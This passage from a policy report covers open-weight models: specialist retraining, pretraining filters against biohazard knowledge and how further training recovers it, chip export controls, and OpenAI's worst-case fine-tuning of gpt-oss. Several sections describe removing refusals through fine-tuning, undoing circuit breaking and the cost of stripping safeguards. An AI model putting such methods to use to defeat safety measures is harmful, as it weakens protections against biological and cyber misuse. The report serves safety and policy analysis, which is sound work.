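Scientific models have since been trained on far larger corpora. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and *Intern-S1* (2025) reports more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data in its pretraining, about 500 times the size of Cisco's corpus. The laboratory then applied reinforcement learning, and it ranks the finished model among the best open models in general reasoning and alongside the best closed ones in scientific reasoning. Those rankings reflect a strong base model and both stages of training, so they do not show how much the scientific text contributed. In March 2026 the laboratory released the trillion-parameter model described in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026).

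Cell2Sentence gives a language model something it is unlikely to have read before. Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell. The method lists the names of the genes in order of activity, which turns the measurement into a "cell sentence" that a language model can learn to predict. To turn a sentence back into measurements, it uses a fitted line,

activity ≈ a − b × log(rank),

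where rank is the gene's position in the list, and a and b are constants. This loses little information, according to *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026). One version started from Pythia-410m, a small open model, and used the 200 most active genes in each of more than 57 million human and mouse cells. That comes to over 11 billion gene names.

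C2S-Scale (2025), from researchers at Yale and Google, extended the method to models with up to 27 billion parameters, the largest of them built on Google's Gemma 2. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as competitive with models designed specifically for cell data, but notes that it needs large curated datasets and several expensive stages of training. Running the models can also take a lot of computing time. The OneK1K benchmark's full comparison excludes the small Pythia version because generating the cells would have occupied one chip for several weeks.

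### Specialists against newer general models

Cisco later gave Foundation-Sec more extensive post-training, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Cisco fine-tuned the model on about 2 million worked examples from a Gemini model, more than a quarter of them on cybersecurity, and then applied reinforcement learning. The paper gives the size of the original security corpus as 8 billion tokens, not 5.1 billion. The table compares the resulting model with GPT-5, Cisco's earlier chat version and Meta's own chat version of Llama.

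| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Foundation-Sec Instruct | Foundation-Sec Reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying vulnerabilities | 53.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| The same, with records from 2024 and 2025 | 47.3 | 61.6 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| Threat-intelligence questions | 60.7 | 65.0 | 69.1 | 81.9 |
| Multi-step threat analysis | 33.5 | 36.4 | 41.1 | 64.3 |
| SecBench | 74.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 88.8 |

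An 8-billion-parameter specialist can match GPT-5 at classifying vulnerabilities, even recent ones not seen in training. GPT-5 is far ahead at almost everything else, and it is no longer OpenAI's best model. Similarly, after post-training, RedSage beats GPT-5 at classifying vulnerabilities, by 76.7 to 74.2, but trails it by 5 points on average over the nine security tests. A hospital or security team can also run a small specialist on its own machines, without sending private data to anyone.

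In medicine, newer general models quickly overtook the specialists. Jeong and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B, with no medical adaptation, scored higher on a public medical leaderboard than the 70-billion-parameter version of Meditron, which was built on the previous generation of Llama.

### How much comes from the base?

For broad knowledge, the choice of base model matters most. In tests by Suryanto and colleagues, Qwen3-8B without security training scored an average of 3.9 points higher than Foundation-Sec. Switching from Llama to Qwen added 5.4 points, while continued pretraining added 1.5 points to Llama and 3.8 to Qwen.

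Continued pretraining helps most when a task depends on narrow facts that the base model has rarely seen. Qwen3-8B was slightly worse than Llama at classifying vulnerabilities, but it surpassed Llama after further training on security text.

Post-training determines how well a model applies its knowledge. Cisco's chat and reasoning models share the same continued pretraining, but the reasoning model scored 9 points higher on recent vulnerabilities. Part of that difference comes from its training examples, which included questions about the same catalogues. Post-training supplied nearly all of the measured ability to find flawed files.

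A specialist model therefore loses much of its value when a better base model comes out, but its training corpus remains useful. At Meta's training speed, training an 8-billion-parameter model on one pass through Cisco's 5.1 billion tokens takes about 500 H100 hours, so a lab that has kept its corpus can repeat the training on each new release with little compute.

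## Does leaving hazardous text out of pretraining still help after further training?

Cisco's security model probably improved because its new training text included records that ordinary web filters remove. Some developers of open-weight models deliberately remove text to keep the model from learning about subjects such as biological weapons.

Most other safety measures change how a model answers without removing what it learned in pretraining. A model post-trained to refuse a question usually still has the answer in its weights, and further training can remove the refusal. Developers can also try to erase knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning, but a few hundred steps of further training have usually brought it back. A model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance*, the announcement of the best-known experiment on this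 idea by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model that never learned the subject is of little use to an attacker, even with all its refusals removed.

### A two-stage filter

A pretraining collection has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, describes a two-stage filter. A simple program first checks each document against a list of specialist terms. About 92 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training set. A small language model, trained on labelled examples, then reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The developer chooses a cut-off and discards everything above it. A stricter cut-off catches more hazardous text but also removes more ordinary biology.

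Filtering took 80 H100 chips about a day and a half, and the whole process used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed to train one model. Mistakes are a bigger problem than compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among the difficulties. Outsiders also can't check most filters. Some developers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, say they filtered for safety, but EleutherAI points out that none of them describes how.

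### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more specialist and instructional text. The team then tested the models on public questions about biology that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself. The test has two versions, and guessing scores 25 on each.

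| Filter | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | The same, each answer scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Term list only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list, then both stages in the final phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering reduced the model's score to about chance when the model could not compare the answers with each other. With ordinary multiple choice, filtering removed only 40 to 50 per cent of the score above chance. Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at guessing. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

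General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a similar partial effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter cut the model's margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved useful abilities.

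### After 300 million more tokens

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on text about the excluded subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods.

Models pretrained without hazardous text also did not regain the missing knowledge when trained further on unrelated encyclopedia articles, but the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. This matters because many labs adapt released models for harmless purposes and could remove a less durable safeguard by accident.

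In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the 305 million tokens as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, which does not make it a safety threshold. They estimate that the chip time for one such run costs about $50. A model that matches the unfiltered one is also not necessarily dangerous, since the unfiltered model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

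Filtering does not help when the information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard without a particular passage and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using it, but no combination of defences worked when the team both trained the model further and supplied the passage. The team notes that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. That is a reasonable point about simple facts, but less so about a capable model that can combine many documents and reason about them. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that even aggressive filtering won't remain effective as models improve.

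### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a mostly unrelated article can contain a few relevant sentences. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with 1/30 for document filtering.

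In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, which a filtered model learns too, while larger models learn more about the subject itself.

It is less clear whether larger filtered models resist further training better. Roland and colleagues trained their filtered models on only about half a million tokens of the excluded subjects, and expect partial recovery with many more. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models until they caught up with unfiltered ones. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with the strictest filter needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as models treated with unlearning. But relative to their pretraining, larger filtered models needed less further training to catch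 up than smaller ones.

Rathi and Radford also warn that the benefit could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. Missed documents already weaken filtering in small models. When Roland and colleagues left half of their data unlabelled, the filtered model learned the excluded subjects about as well as an ordinary model does after 85 per cent of its training. They got better results by storing what the model learns about each hazardous subject in a separate module, which a developer can delete before release.

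### Evo 2 and the protein models

Evo 2, which predicts and generates DNA, is the best-known biological model with deliberate gaps in its training data. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. They trained the model on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life and published the weights, code and dataset, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). NVIDIA, which helped develop it, lists versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters.

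The resulting model is poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans, according to the review of evidence in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). When its developers prompted it to generate such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Later studies, including *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training can restore some of the missing ability.

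Nobody has published an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these studies cannot show how much of the lost ability came back. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison possible for protein models by training versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made predictions about viral proteins worse, especially in the larger models, and had almost no effect on predictions about other proteins.

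Further training on the omitted data restored nearly all of the lost performance at every model size within about 1.3 billion tokens. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of its pretraining compute as estimated by the 6ND rule, and cost less than $80 in chip time.

The compute needed for recovery rose with model size, from about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 650 million parameters to between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Larger models learned faster from each step of further training, but filtering had also set them back further, so they needed more tokens as well as more compute. Because the pretraining budget was the same at every size, the share of it needed for recovery also grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Their tests measured only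 how well the models predict proteins, which is far removed from the ability to cause harm.

### Three hundred million tokens against trillions

The further training in *Deep Ignorance* is tiny by the standards of the companies and national projects that build on released weights.

| Further training | Tokens | Multiple of the *Deep Ignorance* test |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* test | 305 million | 1 |
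| Cisco's Foundation-Sec | 5.1 billion | 17 |
| Singapore's SEA-LION, 70B | 200 billion | 660 |
| Poland's Bielik 11B v3 | 1.1 trillion | 3,600 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.5 trillion | 18,000 |

All of these actors could easily train on 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps could almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost.

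However, the multiples overstate how much more an actor could teach the model about an excluded subject. The *Deep Ignorance* test used only text about that subject, whereas the Bielik team trained on general text in 32 languages. A trillion tokens of Polish news, for example, would probably teach a model little of the virology left out of its pretraining.

A lab could still accidentally undo a filter. The mildest filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 0.9 per cent of the documents in the main phase. If a second developer's web text has a similar share of such documents, and they are of average length, a trillion tokens would include about 9 billion that the first developer would have removed. Much of that text is probably harmless, and nobody has tested whether it would matter. But the test with encyclopedia articles offers little reassurance about a run of this kind, and a second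 developer who wants to keep the safeguard would have to filter its own text too.

### Who has the missing text?

O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be a tighter limit than compute. They tested with a research dataset of about 24,000 documents that others had assembled. Making that dataset, along with related ones and their test questions, cost more than $200,000, about 4,000 times the cost of the chip time for one run. Genuinely dangerous material should be harder to collect, because much of it is not public and judging whether it is correct takes an expert.

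This argument is much weaker for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of what they needed is already public. Their results still support the idea that the data itself matters. When they excluded only some groups of viruses, the models mostly stayed good at the others, so ability did not spread easily between groups. However, some of the lost ability returned after training on data that the filter had allowed, so withholding the excluded data would not give complete protection.

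Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to control access to the data directly. They propose sorting data about disease-causing organisms into five levels. The lowest level, which would cover the vast majority of biological data, would have no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment and receive only results that had passed a check. The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already public. It also assumes that a model can't reach the same ability by learning from other, unrestricted data, an assumption they say needs more testing.

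The other limit is skill, since an actor has to assess the text, prepare it and train the model without ruining it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, and that general AI models can now help people remove such safeguards. As those models improve, lack of skill becomes less of an obstacle.

Neither limit is likely to stop a state. A government with its own research institutes can employ both the biologists and the engineers, and it may hold data no one else has seen. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a model might gain from state-controlled or proprietary datasets. Filtering probably protects most against individuals and small groups, who have neither the text nor the experts.

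### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment shows whether compute or data is the real limit for a large language model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared pretraining filters as a priority, along with tests of whether removed knowledge can easily return.

A useful test would use a harmless subject such as medicine, as Rathi and Radford did. Researchers would train two large models that differ only in whether their pretraining included the subject. They would then train copies of both further, varying the total number of tokens separately from the amount of distinct text on the subject. If the filtered model caught up by training repeatedly on a small collection of text about the subject, compute would be enough to make up for the filtering. If it stalled until the researchers added new text, the limit would be access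 to the missing text. Comparing the filtered model with a third model, trained from random weights on the same further text, would show how much the filtered weights still helped in learning the excluded subject.

The *Deep Ignorance* models were pretrained on too few tokens for this, since a trillion more would be nearly twice the original number. Two models like Llama 3.1 8B would be more realistic, but each would take about 32 times as much compute to pretrain as one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, by the 6ND rule.

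## How much do released weights help developers short of advanced chips?

A state with its own data and engineers may still lack chips. Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, partly to slow the training of Chinese models. Published weights complicate this policy because anyone who downloads them gets the result of a long training run without needing the chips used for it.

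### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that exchanged data with each other more slowly, and the 2023 rule restricted those versions too. The bureau later added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need for fast access to a model's weights.

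The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. For the Chinese market, Nvidia designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in the 2023 rule. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, so it is slow at training but fairly good at generating text, which depends more on how quickly the chip can read the weights from memory.

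The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again that July. It loosened controls much further in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. An eligible chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20.

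The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba and Tencent, but the Chinese government restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

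Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world. But a company that rents computing time never receives the chips. The bureau issued a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

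Reports differ on how the rule treats rented computing. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) says that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, and that the rule took effect immediately. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes a complete ban on advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely.

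### The diffusion rule and its exemption for open weights

A government can also try to control the weights themselves. The bureau first did this in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, when it issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, and applications faced a presumption of denial. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the rule exempted open-weight models because they had used less compute. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, so a Chinese lab could have loosened American controls by publishing a strong enough model.

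The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also limited further training. Data centre operators with special approval could fine-tune a controlled model for customers outside a list of trusted countries, but only with up to 25 per cent of the operations used for its original training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that allowed 2.5 × 10²⁵, about four times what Moonshot used for both rounds of Kimi K2.5's pretraining. As a proportion of the original training, the limit was much lower than what Cursor says it used, which was about three times its base model's compute.

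On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A year later, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still referred to this non-enforcement policy.

The US government has since restricted a closed model without the diffusion rule. In June 2026 it limited exports of Anthropic's Mythos, which halted its use overseas, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*. Such an order can cut off a service that runs on the developer's computers, but it can't remove weights that people have already downloaded.

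### The saving in chip-years

The time a training run takes on a single chip, in years, is

chip-years = C / (s × u × 3.16 × 10⁷),

where C is the compute in FLOP, s is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the last number is the seconds in a year. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, so 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption. On H20s, the same run would have taken

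3.8 × 10²⁵ / (1.48 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 20,300 chip-years.

The table gives the same calculation for other runs, using the 6ND rule for compute.

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | H20 chip-years | H200 chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 20,300 | 3,000 |
| The same model, 1 trillion further tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 190 |
| Kimi K2.5, both rounds of pretraining | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 3,200 | 470 |
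| The same model, 1 trillion further tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 100 | 15 |

A lab with 10,000 H20s would need two years to repeat Meta's run but about seven weeks to train the released model on another trillion tokens. With 10,000 H200s, repeating Meta's run would take 16 weeks and the further training would take one week. The release therefore matters far more to a lab restricted to H20s than to one that can buy H200s.

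In 2026, the download is worth far less than 20,300 chip-years. A lab short of chips would now train a mixture of experts rather than a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2.5, a much stronger mixture of experts, with about 16 per cent of the dense model's compute. The chip-year estimate for Kimi K2.5 may be somewhat low, since mixtures of experts usually use chips less fully. The release was worth more in July 2024, when developers had less experience with efficient designs.

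### What the lab still needs chips for

A downloaded base model doesn't reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. If Cursor's figure is right, all the training it added to Kimi K2.5 to make Composer 2 would take about 9,500 chip-years on H20s. A lab short of chips could do a much shorter run, as Harvey did with Kimi K3, but should expect smaller gains.

Training a large model also takes a minimum number of chips, however long the lab is willing to wait. The usual methods of training all of a model's weights use about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which hold the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. For Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, that is about 45 terabytes, or the memory of about 470 H20s, not counting working memory. LoRA, the method Harvey used, needs far less memory.

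Experiments, such as EdgeRunner AI's dozens of trial runs, also use chips. A lab with few chips has to choose between running such trials and giving the chips to the main run.

Serving users is often the largest continuing need for compute, although processing a token for a user takes only a third of the compute needed to train on one. Suppose 10 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, or 100 billion tokens in total. Serving them with Llama 3.1 405B for a month would take about as many operations as training the model on another trillion tokens. This would require about 16,000 H20s even at 40 per cent of peak speed, which text generation rarely reaches. Kimi K2.5 would need about 1,250 because it uses far fewer parameters per token, and pruning could reduce the number further.

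Moonshot seems to have run short of chips for serving its models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) links to a report that the company said demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit. Publishing the weights may have reduced the load on those chips, since other companies can run the model on their own hardware.

### From Llama to Kimi

Chinese developers used Meta's weights early on. ChatBIT and the other known military projects were small, but stronger labs also used Meta's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models and several Qwen models on reasoning examples from its own R1. The start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture but not its weights for its 2023 model Yi-34B, which it trained from scratch on about 3 trillion tokens. Using Llama's architecture saved design work and made the model compatible with existing software, but saved no training compute.

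Chinese labs did their own pretraining for the country's leading model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. Little or none of the compute behind China's best current models therefore came from Llama's weights, although engineers probably learned a good deal by working with those weights.

By 2026, American companies such as Cursor and Harvey were building on Chinese weights. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Export controls don't limit how many chips these companies can buy. Starting from a strong model saves them money and time. The House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China found that no American open-weight model competed on both price and performance.

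Kimi K3 also renewed debate about whether the controls work. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote in July that China's lag had shrunk from six to eight months to "a matter of weeks". K3 trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's tests.

A strong Chinese model may still have been trained on American chips. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3. Alibaba's and Huawei's chips can run the finished model, but running a model is much easier than training it. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad. It doesn't describe the signs, so the report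 is weak evidence about any particular model. The House committees also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs and copy their abilities, which would have saved both research and compute.

### Who is short of chips now?

Russia and Iran face tighter limits than China, and developers in both have built on released weights. T-Bank, a Russian online bank under American sanctions, built T-pro, released in 2024, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. Its model card describes about 140 billion tokens of further pretraining, or 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. That would take about 15 chip-years on H20s, or three weeks on 256 of them, compared with about 1,900 chip-years for Alibaba's pretraining of the base model. Russia's Sberbank has also trained a large model from scratch, the 702-billion-parameter GigaChat 3 Ultra.

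The documented Iranian projects are much smaller. Researchers at the University of Tehran made PersianMind by adding 10,000 Persian tokens to Llama 2 7B's vocabulary and training the model on about 2 billion tokens of text. One H20 could do that training in a little over two weeks. The Iranian company Part AI built its Dorna model on Llama 3 8B. Chip controls would hardly have slowed work at this scale, but the same computers could not have come close to pretraining the base models. Neither project shows what a government programme could do in secret.

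Countries on good terms with Washington can be short of chips too. Singapore and Brazil, where researchers built SEA-LION and Curió, are among the five countries that now need the additional licences. South Korea is not one of the five, but its national project also has few chips compared with the leaders.

### Do open releases undo the controls?

One view is that publishing weights gives developers the benefit of computing power that export controls are meant to deny them. The T-pro figures support this, since the bank's own training took less than one per cent of the compute used to train the base model. Customs checks also can't stop a sanctioned user from copying the weights.

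Defenders of the controls can answer that a release transfers only past training. Frontier models keep improving, so a country that can't pretrain its own depends on others to keep publishing new ones, and it still needs chips to adapt and serve each one. This argument was more persuasive when the best open models were far behind. With Kimi K3 close to the frontier in July 2026, a state without large clusters could get a nearly current model for free. In November the best Chinese model was still only slightly behind the best American one.

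The second argument is strongest for deployment and reinforcement learning, because a better base model doesn't reduce the compute they need. Modest hardware is enough for a government to run a model for a few thousand analysts, but not to serve a whole population or train agents at Cursor's scale. Chip controls therefore probably limit how widely a country can use AI more than they limit its access to a good model.

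The supply of new releases is also uncertain and now depends heavily on Chinese labs. The House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If American controls slow Chinese labs, they also slow the releases that Russian and Iranian developers, and many American companies, build on.

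### The debate over banning Chinese models

Kimi K3 led some in Washington to consider limiting Americans' use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, citing Axios, reports that officials discussed procurement limits and security warnings as alternatives to an outright ban. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List. The list mainly restricts what others may export to a company, although the article says that listing the labs would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence. Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over the alleged copying of American models.

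The House chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which became so widespread that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They think models would be harder to trace and remove. They also say a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model, which is the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks, according to the US standards agency NIST. This risk is a strong reason to prepare defences but a weak reason to ban American use, since attackers would ignore the ban.

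In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Tech Brew suggests that the White House left open weights out of its AI framework partly to encourage American companies to release more of them.

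A ban on Chinese open models would restrict American companies like Cursor, but developers in Russia and Iran could keep using them. American open releases would make American companies less reliant on Chinese labs, but Russian and Iranian developers could download those models too.

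## Who must assess a model that a second developer has trained further?

Either the developer that released the weights or the one that trained them further could test what the resulting model can do. Chip controls and bans on use do not test this. The original developer has to judge before release what others might add, because it cannot take the weights back. The second developer knows what it added, but often does not know what the base model had already learned.

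### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama 3 usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those tests reveal little about a model after someone has trained the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, it fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

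The team relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors another model inserted. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require finding hidden text by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program.

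They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures. On separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

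The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges.

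OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model, such as Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. The team did not fine-tune those other models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities.

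Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing a model with earlier releases. A series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models to High without any developer finding a significant increase in risk.

### What a larger budget could add

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a seven-figure dollar budget for chip time, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed, training an 8-billion-parameter model on another trillion tokens costs about $67,000. Such an attacker could therefore afford continued pretraining, but the study tested only post-training.

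OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models had similar biology scores, which suggests that an attacker would gain little by adding more biology text. But halving a dataset is much milder than removing documents completely, and Wallace and colleagues accept that restoring the filtered documents might produce further gains.

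Large companies can also spend far more than the assumed attacker. Cursor's figures for Composer 2 imply about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of added training, which would cost roughly $25 million under the same assumptions. States can spend even more, as South Korea's planned frontier programme shows.

The kind of training also matters, because a second developer could make a model better at cyberattacks without intending to. In the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and stopping too early. Training on hacking challenges did not fix these, but long training on ordinary programming tasks might. Cursor's training, done for entirely commercial reasons, made Kimi K2.5 much better at command-line tasks. The first developer would find such improvements hard to predict from a test that adds only specialist training.

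### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the developer that puts it on the EU market. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a second developer also becomes a provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the second developer used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

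A second developer may be unable to find out or estimate the original compute. The Commission then substitutes a fixed threshold:

- If the original model counts as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

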